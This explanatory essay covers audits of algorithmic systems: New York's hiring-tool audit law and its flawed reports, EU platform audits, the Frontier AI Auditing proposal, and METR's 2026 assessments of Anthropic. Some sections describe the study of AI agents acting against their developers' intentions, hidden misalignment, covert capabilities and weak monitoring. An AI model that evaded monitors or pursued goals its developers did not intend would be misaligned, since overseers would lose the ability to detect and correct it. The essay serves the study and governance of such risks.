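The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City.

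The published impact ratios are a poor guide to hiring tools in general. The 18 employers had posted 13 distinct reports, and only nine of the 386 ratios in them were below 0.8. But auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed said that many tools on the market, if not most, violated the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search and did not answer when the researchers asked about it, though it may have stopped using the tool. This evidence does not prove that employers hide bad results.

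Publication also did little to help applicants. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often found nothing. None of the audit reports explained its figures well enough for an applicant to act on them. Applicants would also need to know how biased the human reviewers were, which no law requires employers to publish.

### Auditors without a right to the data

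Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts, including auditors, between July and December 2023. Most of the auditors supported the law's aims but did not think it worked well.

Many interviewees blamed the law's scope. Those who knew how officials had drafted it said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a tool. In public comments on a late draft of the rules, civil-society groups often asked the department to remove "substantially assist", because employers could use the phrase to exempt themselves, while companies asked to keep it. Some of the researchers had submitted comments on the civil-society side, so they were not neutral, but the employers' replies to Wright and colleagues suggest that exemption is common.

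Auditors also struggled to get data. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often controls the records, and the law does not require vendors to hand them over. Confidentiality agreements between the two companies sometimes blocked access. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. The auditor also warned that the rules barely mention how to choose records, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that "would give stellar results".

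When data on applicants' race or sex was missing, some auditors guessed it from names, although the department forbids using inferred data. One client had no records of gender and assumed that half of its applicants were women because about half of the US population is female.

The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor should do. Some advised clients on how to reduce bias, while others thought an independent auditor should only measure it. A few employers had assigned early audits to another internal department, which the city's definition of independence does not allow.

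### Inside 116 published audits

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every published audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city has no public register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of position. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published any. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination by hiring tools, but the team released its data and code for others to check.

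In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The researchers also counted the sets of results for sex, race and their combinations separately, and 23% of these sets contained a ratio below 0.8. This share is lower because one such set is enough to include a whole audit in the 53%. All of the low ratios were for race or for race and sex combined.

The 53% figure is compatible with the much more favorable count by Wright and colleagues, who counted individual ratios. In an audit with 23 ratios, one low ratio is only 4% of the total. The figure does not show that half of the tools discriminate, because one low ratio is enough for an audit to be included in it, and some ratios are based on so few applicants that they can easily fall below 0.8 by chance.

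Many reports had more basic faults:

- *Invented data.* Of the 44 reports, 16% used test data, and in 9% the researchers couldn't tell what kind of data the auditor had used. Some auditors had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group on average, so they reveal nothing about the tool. In another report, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.
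- *Repeated results.* JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to share some of the same results. The rules allow employers to pool data, but a reader could not tell how a tool had performed at any one of these companies.
- *The wrong comparison.* In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. The choice can change the verdict. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the ratio for the third is 0.70 when the auditor compares it with the first group but 0.84 when the auditor compares it with the second.
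- *Missing details.* The researchers could not find the date when the employer had begun using the tool in 86% of audits, although the law requires it. In 62% they could not identify the job.

Vendors and auditors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the law requires auditors to examine only race and sex. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything. Such claims are audit washing, even if the audit met the city's requirements.

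### How missing records could change a ratio

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. In several, it was missing for well over half of them. The auditor leaves these people out of the calculation, so the published ratio could be far from the true one.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far. Suppose an audit knows of *n* applicants from a group, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants have no recorded group. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected all of them and highest when it selected all of them:

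*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the earlier example, the tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, and the ratio for women was 0.8. Now suppose that another 50 applicants did not record their sex. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the selection rate for women is 40/150, or about 0.27. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio of 0.53. If they were all women whom the tool selected, the rate is 90/150, or 0.6, and the ratio is 1.2. A published ratio of 0.8 could therefore stand for a severe disadvantage or for an advantage. (In the second case, women would be the most selected group, so under the city's definition their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.83.)

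By this method, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of missing records could be below 0.8. However, it is unlikely that everyone with a missing record belongs to one group, and the researchers present the range as an illustration. They also calculated the ratios assuming that the missing applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 25 of the 50 would then be women, and the ratio could be as low as 40/125 divided by 0.5, or 0.64. Under that assumption, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The true share could be lower, because both figures assume the worst outcome for the missing applicants in the group.

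Auditors could narrow the range without learning anyone's sex, because the tool's records show whether it selected each of the 50 people. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the group's selection rate as well. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, it rejected at most 30 women. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the ratio for women must lie between 0.62 and 1.

### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

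The department relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know an employer is using it. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department.

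The 17 potential violations have not been proven, but the comparison shows that null compliance was only part of the problem. An official can see that a published report lacks a required date or ratio without knowing how an employer weighs a score. The department had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but the Comptroller found that it did not use the workbook or consult the office.

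The department accepted most of the recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting advises employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI produced about a fifth of the reports in the study by Gerchick and colleagues, so it would gain business if employers took that advice.

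There are other signs of a stricter approach in 2026. The department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). In October the department proposed a rule on customer service chatbots, according to Sundaram's *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. Neither measure changes what a hiring audit must contain or sets a pass mark.

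### Arguments from employers and defenders

During the drafting, vendors and hiring platforms told the department that the law was too broad and too burdensome. One vendor objected to the ten-day notice period, and one platform wanted companies to be allowed to use an internal team instead of an independent auditor. Employers also face different rules in different places. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points to Illinois, which since January 2026 has required notice when AI is used in employment decisions and prohibited its discriminatory use.

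Employers have a stronger argument for not publishing, which is legal risk. An employer that publishes a ratio below 0.8 gives regulators and rejected applicants evidence to use against it, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that disclose their results as the city's law requires. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could face fines of up to about $547,000, not counting fines for missing notices. But if it expected only a 1% chance of having to pay, the expected cost would be less than $5,500. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise clients not to publish.

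They say that discrimination cases can cost much more than the fines, but the one settlement they cite, over software that rejected older applicants, was for $365,000. The incentive to stay silent comes more from the low likelihood of being fined so far than from the size of the fines. More active enforcement would weaken that incentive. Legislators could also protect employers that publish a poor result and promptly fix the tool, but applicants the tool had already rejected might then find it harder to get compensation.

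Defenders see the law as a useful first attempt. One interviewee compared it to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Another said that audits had led clients to discuss responsible uses of AI and to document their systems. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to bring change in this way, because employers have to ask what their tools do and whether they need them. That might reduce discrimination by algorithms, but nobody knows whether the people who replace a tool will discriminate less. The law has also helped researchers, who could not have discovered the invented data or the wrong comparisons without the published reports.

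### Which faults another law could avoid

Another legislature could avoid many of the problems with New York's audit law by making different choices, but others would probably arise under any law that makes companies audit their tools.

| Problem in New York | A possible remedy | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law applies | Cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer gives it | Disputes over borderline software |
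| Vendors control data but have no duty to share it | Make vendors responsible too | Auditors' dependence on companies for complete records |
| Reports are hard to find, and some employers overwrite old ones | Require employers to file each audit in a public register before using the tool | The need for officials who check the reports |
| A poor ratio has no consequence | Set a threshold, or require an explanation and a repair | A temptation to choose data that passes |
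| Pooled data and median scores hide disparities | Require results for each employer at its real cut-offs | Small samples for many jobs |
| Race or sex is often missing | Require a range for each ratio, and the selection rate of people with missing records | Applicants who prefer not to answer |

The city could have chosen a broader definition of a tool, but it has little power over vendors based elsewhere. A state or national legislature might have more.

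Whether the law should set a pass mark is harder to judge. Without one, an employer can comply and change nothing, but a pass mark would give an auditor who wants repeat business a reason to choose the data or comparison group that lifts a ratio from 0.78 to 0.80. The same temptation exists wherever companies choose and pay their own auditors. A pass mark would therefore work better if the rules also fixed in advance which records and comparisons the auditor must use.

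The small number of published audits is weak evidence against mandatory auditing in general, because New York let employers exempt themselves and barely checked the rest. Missing records and small groups would limit audits even under a clear law and an active regulator. So would auditing only the tool, because recruiters can still treat applicants unequally when they act on its recommendations.

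## Commissioned audits of online platforms and AI developers

In New York, employers and vendors choose and pay the auditors of their own hiring tools. The largest online platforms in the European Union also choose and pay their auditors under the Digital Services Act. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to let in outside assessors, some of whom charge nothing but still depend on the company for access.

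### What an auditor risks by reporting a failure

Suppose an accounting firm makes a profit of €200,000 a year from auditing a platform and expects to keep the client for five more years, for a total of €1 million. If a negative report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the firm €300,000 on average. If the firm softens the report, it runs a 5% risk of being exposed and losing €2 million in damages and lost business, which costs it €100,000 on average. The firm therefore does better by softening the report.

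An audit firm can produce a favorable audit without lying, by accepting a narrow scope, picking a lenient benchmark or describing a failure as room for improvement. HireVue's critics, for example, objected to what its audit left out, not to false figures.

The usual remedies each change one of these amounts, and accountants have tried most of them. Many of the American rules followed the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services, so it had more than the audit fee to lose. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and required a committee of independent board members to choose the auditor.

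*Accreditation* tests whether auditors are competent and gives them a licence that can be revoked, but it doesn't change who pays them. EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, was licensed when it approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard year after year. In 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of the cash it had reported probably did not exist.

*Rotation* reduces the income at stake. If the firm in the example had to give up the client after one more year, a negative report would cost it €60,000 on average, less than it risks losing by softening the report. American rules make an audit's lead partner step aside after five years but let the firm keep the client. EU rules make listed companies, banks and insurers change firms, normally after ten years. But a new auditor has to learn the business from the beginning and may miss problems its predecessor would have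 noticed. Rotation also requires several qualified firms, which AI developers might struggle to find.

*Pooled or public funding* can take the choice of auditor away from the company. Finance offers little evidence about it, because companies nearly everywhere hire their own auditors. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). About half of 473 industrial plants, chosen at random, were put under a new system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it can't show how much the central fund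 contributed.

*Liability* penalizes auditors for bad audits, but a large enough penalty can destroy the auditor. Arthur Andersen's 2002 conviction for obstructing justice effectively ended the firm, leaving companies with one fewer large auditor to choose from. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. An AI auditor could face claims far beyond its assets if a model it had approved caused a disaster, so it might refuse the riskiest clients or hedge every finding.

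An *oversight board* makes a softened report more likely to be exposed. If the chance of exposure in the example rises from 5% to 20%, a softened report costs €400,000 on average, more than an honest one. Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Its inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Inspection has not made accountants reliable, but it helps show how often they fall short.

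Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar board for auditors of AI developers. The government would approve the board's standards, and the board could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to observe waiting periods before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, since a developer can still influence a well-qualified firm that it pays.

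### Yearly audits of platforms under Article 37

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance with the Act at least once a year. The audit covers their obligations under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to children and elections, and any commitments they have made under its codes of conduct. Companies must give the auditor all relevant data, admit the auditor to their premises and answer questions. This is much more access than researchers can obtain under Article 40, which covers the same companies.

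Some of the Act's safeguards come from financial auditing. An auditor cannot sell the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It also cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the company chooses the auditor, and the Act creates neither an accreditation scheme nor a board to inspect auditors' work.

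Auditors can give a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, they judge compliance with each obligation separately, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that meets 59 of 60 obligations receives the same overall opinion as one that meets 20, so the separate conclusions are much more informative.

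Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the measures. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, but can remove confidential information first.

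The first audits appeared in late 2024. Most companies hired one of the four largest accounting firms, but X hired FTI Consulting, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, hired Holistic AI, an AI assessment company. Several of the audits, including X's, ended in a negative overall opinion, so paying the auditor did not guarantee a clean report. However, the rule that one failure makes the overall opinion negative leaves auditors little room to be generous in that opinion. An auditor who wanted to help a client would have more freedom in judging the individual obligations.

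The Act requires, for example, "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks that a platform identifies. To audit a platform's protection of children, an auditor could check that a policy exists, that staff follow it, or that children see harmful material less often. A platform could pass the first two checks and fail the third. Researchers had warned about auditors' discretion before the Act passed. *Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) described a risk of "audit capture", in which auditors come to serve the platforms they examine. A few very large clients can have considerable power over the firms that compete for their work.

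The Commission has continued to investigate platforms itself. It opened its case against X in December 2023, almost a year before X's first audit became public, so that audit cannot have prompted the €120 million fine that followed. ChatGPT's search function will also come under Article 37. If OpenAI follows the same timetable as the first platforms, its first audit will be due around January 2028.

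### Auditing a developer as well as its models

A platform audit under Article 37 checks whether a company complies with existing law. Developers of the most capable AI models often face no comparable list of legal duties, so auditors may have to start from the companies' own claims. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need secure access to non-public information to do this.

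Brundage and colleagues' proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Testing a finished model addresses only part of this. Suppose a developer's public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, but the company's engineers use a version without the safeguards, and dozens of contractors can copy the model's parameters. The chatbot could pass every test while the company remained a serious danger. They call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats one component as if it represented the whole organisation.

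They therefore want auditors to examine software, computing hardware and how the company makes decisions. An auditor might ask who can delay a release, and whether managers have ever overruled the safety team to meet a deadline. Findings would carry an expiry condition, since a company can change a model or its safeguards within days. Auditors would combine periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

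### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can both report that a developer's safeguards work, although one spent two weeks testing a chatbot and the other spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much confidence each finding deserves. The developer's claim that its safeguards prevent cyberattacks can illustrate the differences:

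- *AAL-1.* Auditors mainly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company provides. They might try to defeat the chatbot's safeguards through a test account, and take the company's word that customers use the same version. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for all frontier AI. In January 2026 they considered it the peak of current practice.
- *AAL-2.* Auditors receive more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the organisation. They might read records of past misuse, interview safety staff and find out who can use the unprotected version. This is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
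- *AAL-3.* Auditors take still fewer claims on trust and check more of them directly. They might confirm for themselves that the model they tested is the one running on the company's servers. Auditors do not yet have the technology or organisation to work at this level.
- *AAL-4.* Auditors can rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. In the example, they would need strong evidence that the company had not forged its records or hidden a second system. This is also not yet feasible.

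Higher levels take more time and money because auditors verify more for themselves. A level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the developer, so auditors could conclude from an AAL-2 audit that a developer is dangerous. An advertisement that mentioned only the level could easily mislead customers about the developer's safety.

Many of the paper's contributors have a stake in the market it describes. They include staff of UL Solutions, a testing company; the AI Underwriting Company; and METR and Apollo Research, which assess frontier models. Their stake doesn't make the proposal wrong, and they know the practical obstacles well. But they are probably less likely than people without such a stake to conclude that more auditing isn't worth its cost.

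### What METR could examine during 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, worked under several arrangements in 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a four-week pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR studied the risk that AI agents working inside these companies could act against their developers' intentions. This risk suits the organisation-wide approach of Brundage and colleagues, because a company can use such agents for months without releasing them. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that assessing a company periodically is much more promising for this risk than assessing a single model at its public release.

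Assessments of single models have continued, often under tighter limits. In September METR (2026) published a preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. As part of the work, METR tested the model on five tasks, using a programming interface it could access for 10 business days. Anthropic paid nothing, but it could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR examined whether the model would dramatically speed up the company's AI research. It did not try to verify compliance with Anthropic's own risk thresholds or establish whether the model had particular alignment properties, which concern whether a model behaves as its developers intended.

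Anthropic widened METR's access the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, to narrow the gap between what the company and evaluators know about its systems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six team members received company equipment and workspace, but Anthropic could still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. This arrangement seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, though the level also depends on how much of the company's account the team checks.

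### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's best-known review of the year relied on much less access. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers three kinds of catastrophic risk, including misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic supports its assessment of this risk with eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, so they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company would probably prevent a catastrophe from more limited misalignment. The report also includes a review of the argument by Anthropic's own AI, Claude.

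Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic engaged them before announcing the wider access, so they did not benefit from it. The company could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

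The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July 2026 had been low. However, they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the company's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

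The reviewers' conclusion is short-lived because it rests on the model being too weak to cause a catastrophe. A stronger successor would need a new assessment. If the reviewers had instead found strong evidence that the safeguards worked, some of that evidence might have applied to the successor too.

Jurkovic and colleagues had only the report to work from. They could find gaps in Anthropic's reasoning and compare its claims with the evidence it cited, but they could not rerun its tests, inspect its monitoring records or look for evidence it had left out. Their agreement is therefore an expert judgement of the company's case and does not confirm the facts behind it.

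The public could see even less, because Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its report. These examples led METR's reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR said so in its review, but outsiders could not see the examples and judge for themselves how serious they were.

In May, METR had also agreed with a conclusion while rejecting the evidence offered for it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the company's evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including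 its own tests of the model. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated corrections to Anthropic's report, so even a review based mainly on documents can improve what a company publishes.

### More access brought more redactions

On 5 November METR published two documents from its assessment under the wider access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines another part of the August report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This challenge is more specific than a complaint about weak evidence, because a company is supposed to change its precautions when a threshold is crossed.

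METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it.

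The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. If a redacted document had only recorded how many hours a model saved, readers could reasonably trust METR to copy the number correctly. When experts have to weigh conflicting evidence, readers must trust their judgement as well as their honesty. The October review contained no redactions, but METR had seen less information. Wider access therefore helped the evaluators more than it helped the public check their findings.

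Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could challenge the conclusions, and everyone could judge which evaluators were competent. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Commercial secrecy kept the November assessment far short of this level of disclosure.

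Cotra also doubts that verification should come first. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to prove or disprove, and scientists have no settled way to measure the risk. An auditor can check that a developer ran a test it promised, but this offers little reassurance if nobody knows whether the test detects the problem. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditors need meaningful standards. For now, their proposal is easier to apply to information security, where an auditor can ask who has access to a model, than to misalignment.

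### Whether METR is independent enough

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The paper also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

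Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Those conditions address the fee in the accounting example, but not access. An organisation whose reputation depends on its access to frontier developers could suffer if one of them withdrew it, even if no developer pays it. METR has strongly criticised Anthropic in its reviews under these conditions, but the reviews can't show whether an evaluator with a legal right to continued access would have been harsher.

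Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. It denied that the decision concerned safety or speaking out. According to the Associated Press, the three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, and Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

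### Two California bills about auditors

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they approach catastrophic risks, including their use of outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to commission an audit. Two other bills introduced that year dealt more directly with auditors, though neither had become law by the end of 2025.

As passed by the state Assembly in 2025, AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before conducting any AI audit mandated by state law. The agency would publish information about the auditors and let people report misconduct. The bill also set rules for audit reports and conflicts of interest. Enrolment would make auditors easier to identify and complain about, but it is weaker than accreditation, which requires them to demonstrate their competence first.

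An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a reason to volunteer for certification. The state would have approved private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Because developers would have chosen their own certifier, certifiers could have competed by being lenient. The state could have withdrawn its approval from a lax certifier, but perhaps only after a certified model had hurt someone, who might then have found it harder to win compensation.

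### Building expertise or protecting companies

The strongest argument for commissioned audits is that outsiders cannot learn to examine frontier developers without inside access. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in the UK and the United States found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Auditors who work with several companies can also recognise mistakes they have seen elsewhere and spread better methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR gained experience auditing from the inside in 2026, when it moved from reviewing documents to working within a company, and a future regulator could hire people with such experience.

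The same arrangement underlies the argument that such audits protect companies. A developer can choose which auditors get access, limit what they publish and then cite their presence as proof of openness, which can become audit washing. Gyges goes further, writing that Anthropic seems to be trying to evade oversight when it suggests that embedded METR staff would be a meaningful check on the company. Brundage and colleagues themselves list legal protection as a benefit for companies, since an audit could help show in court that a developer or its customers had taken reasonable care. They also expect audited companies to win government contracts and get insurance more easily.

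These benefits can be legitimate. A company that takes more care should find it easier to prove that it did, and one that gained nothing from an audit might never agree to one. They become a problem when a company gets them whatever the auditor finds. The early version of SB 813 would at least have required a model to have a certificate. In the voluntary reviews of Anthropic, by contrast, METR twice called the company's evidence inadequate, but no rule required Anthropic to change its plans. US securities rules are stricter. If an auditor concludes that a listed company's accounts are misleading, the company cannot use them to meet its annual reporting duty and has to correct them.

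## What audits cannot settle

Better access, stricter rules and independent funding would fix many of the problems with commissioned audits. But an audit is the wrong way to answer some questions about AI. Even a sound finding can go out of date, and a company can use an audit to gain trust it hasn't earned.

### Harms with no agreed measure

Suppose police install face recognition cameras in a city square, and attendance at a monthly protest there falls from 1,000 people to 800. The cameras may have frightened 200 people away, or the cause may have been something else, such as rain. Testing the software, even on a million faces, would not tell an auditor which, because the cameras have no record of the people who stayed at home. Even if the auditor could prove that the cameras kept 200 people away, nobody has set a limit on how many would be acceptable.

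Birhane and colleagues cite this chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power as examples of harms that audits can't fully address. An audit needs a specific target and a stated expectation, and concentrated power often provides neither. If three vendors sell hiring tools that all pass their audits, and one vendor then buys the other two, each tool performs as before but employers have lost their alternatives. According to the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, Cathy O'Neil, whose consultancy audited HireVue, has said she would never audit Facebook because its harms are too diffuse and systemic.

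Ecosystem audits could cover some of these harms. Environmental damage is probably the easiest to audit, because an auditor can measure how much electricity and water a data centre uses and compare the figures with a published target. In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) propose widening audits in this direction. To study a chilling effect, an auditor could ask residents whether they now avoid the square, and ask the same of people near a similar square without cameras. The answers could show who is afraid and why, but not how much fear a city should tolerate.

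An auditor could also document a company's power by reading its contracts and checking whether a customer can afford to leave. Competition authorities already have legal tests for mergers and unfair conduct, but the AI Now Institute notes that these authorities' efforts to obtain company data have stayed separate from the debate about algorithmic accountability. Birhane and colleagues conclude that campaigns against such harms will probably also need moral or rights-based arguments.

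Other harms remain unexamined only because auditors lack power. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) observes that researchers audit online platforms more often than algorithms in policing, hiring, insurance or banking, and attributes this to unequal power rather than importance. Anyone can query a search engine, but a bank can refuse auditors access to its files. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey of 189 people involved in auditing, whose biggest problems were getting organisations to agree to an audit and having no means of enforcement.

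*Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) points out that auditors can also overlook harms that ordinary users notice quickly once a system is in use. These harms are measurable, so an organisation shouldn't be able to use the limits of auditing as an excuse.

### The wrong task, done well

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe the health-care algorithm that ranked patients by expected cost as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They warn of "bias laundering", in which an institution turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, then presents the system to the public with the authority of an audit. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

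The audit by Obermeyer and colleagues shows that an audit can also expose a badly chosen target. They could judge the scores against patients' health because everyone agreed that the programme should help the sickest patients. An audit is much less useful when people disagree about the goal. A focus on fairness can crowd out a question that the AI Now Institute quotes from the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

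Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to include a "power test" of four questions. An auditor could apply them to the software that ranked applications for rent grants in the earlier example:

- *Who defined the problem?* The auditor would find out who decided to rank applicants, whether the city considered a lottery or a larger fund, and why it thought the chosen data represented need.
- *Who controls the system?* The contract should give the city access to test results and records of changes, and let it switch vendors without losing its data.
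- *Who benefits, and who bears the errors?* The city might save staff time while tenants spend weeks gathering documents and appealing.
- *Who can contest the decision?* A tenant should be able to correct the data and reach an official who can change the result before an eviction. Tenants should also have a say in the software's purpose before the city uses it.

Parts of this test already exist. In its risk framework, the US standards institute NIST asks organisations to decide whether an AI system is appropriate at all, and UNESCO asks in its impact assessment whether adopting AI is justified. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess effects on fundamental rights, but only encourages them to involve affected groups "where appropriate". Ragnedda and Ruiu would add the missing questions to existing assessments and purchasing reviews instead of creating a new agency.

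Asking the four questions would uncover facts that a fairness score leaves out, but those facts don't determine what should follow. If the auditor reports that the city never considered a lottery and never consulted tenants, the decision whether to stop using the software still belongs to the city council or a court, since nobody elected the auditor. Without a body that is able and willing to refuse the software, the power test could become a formality.

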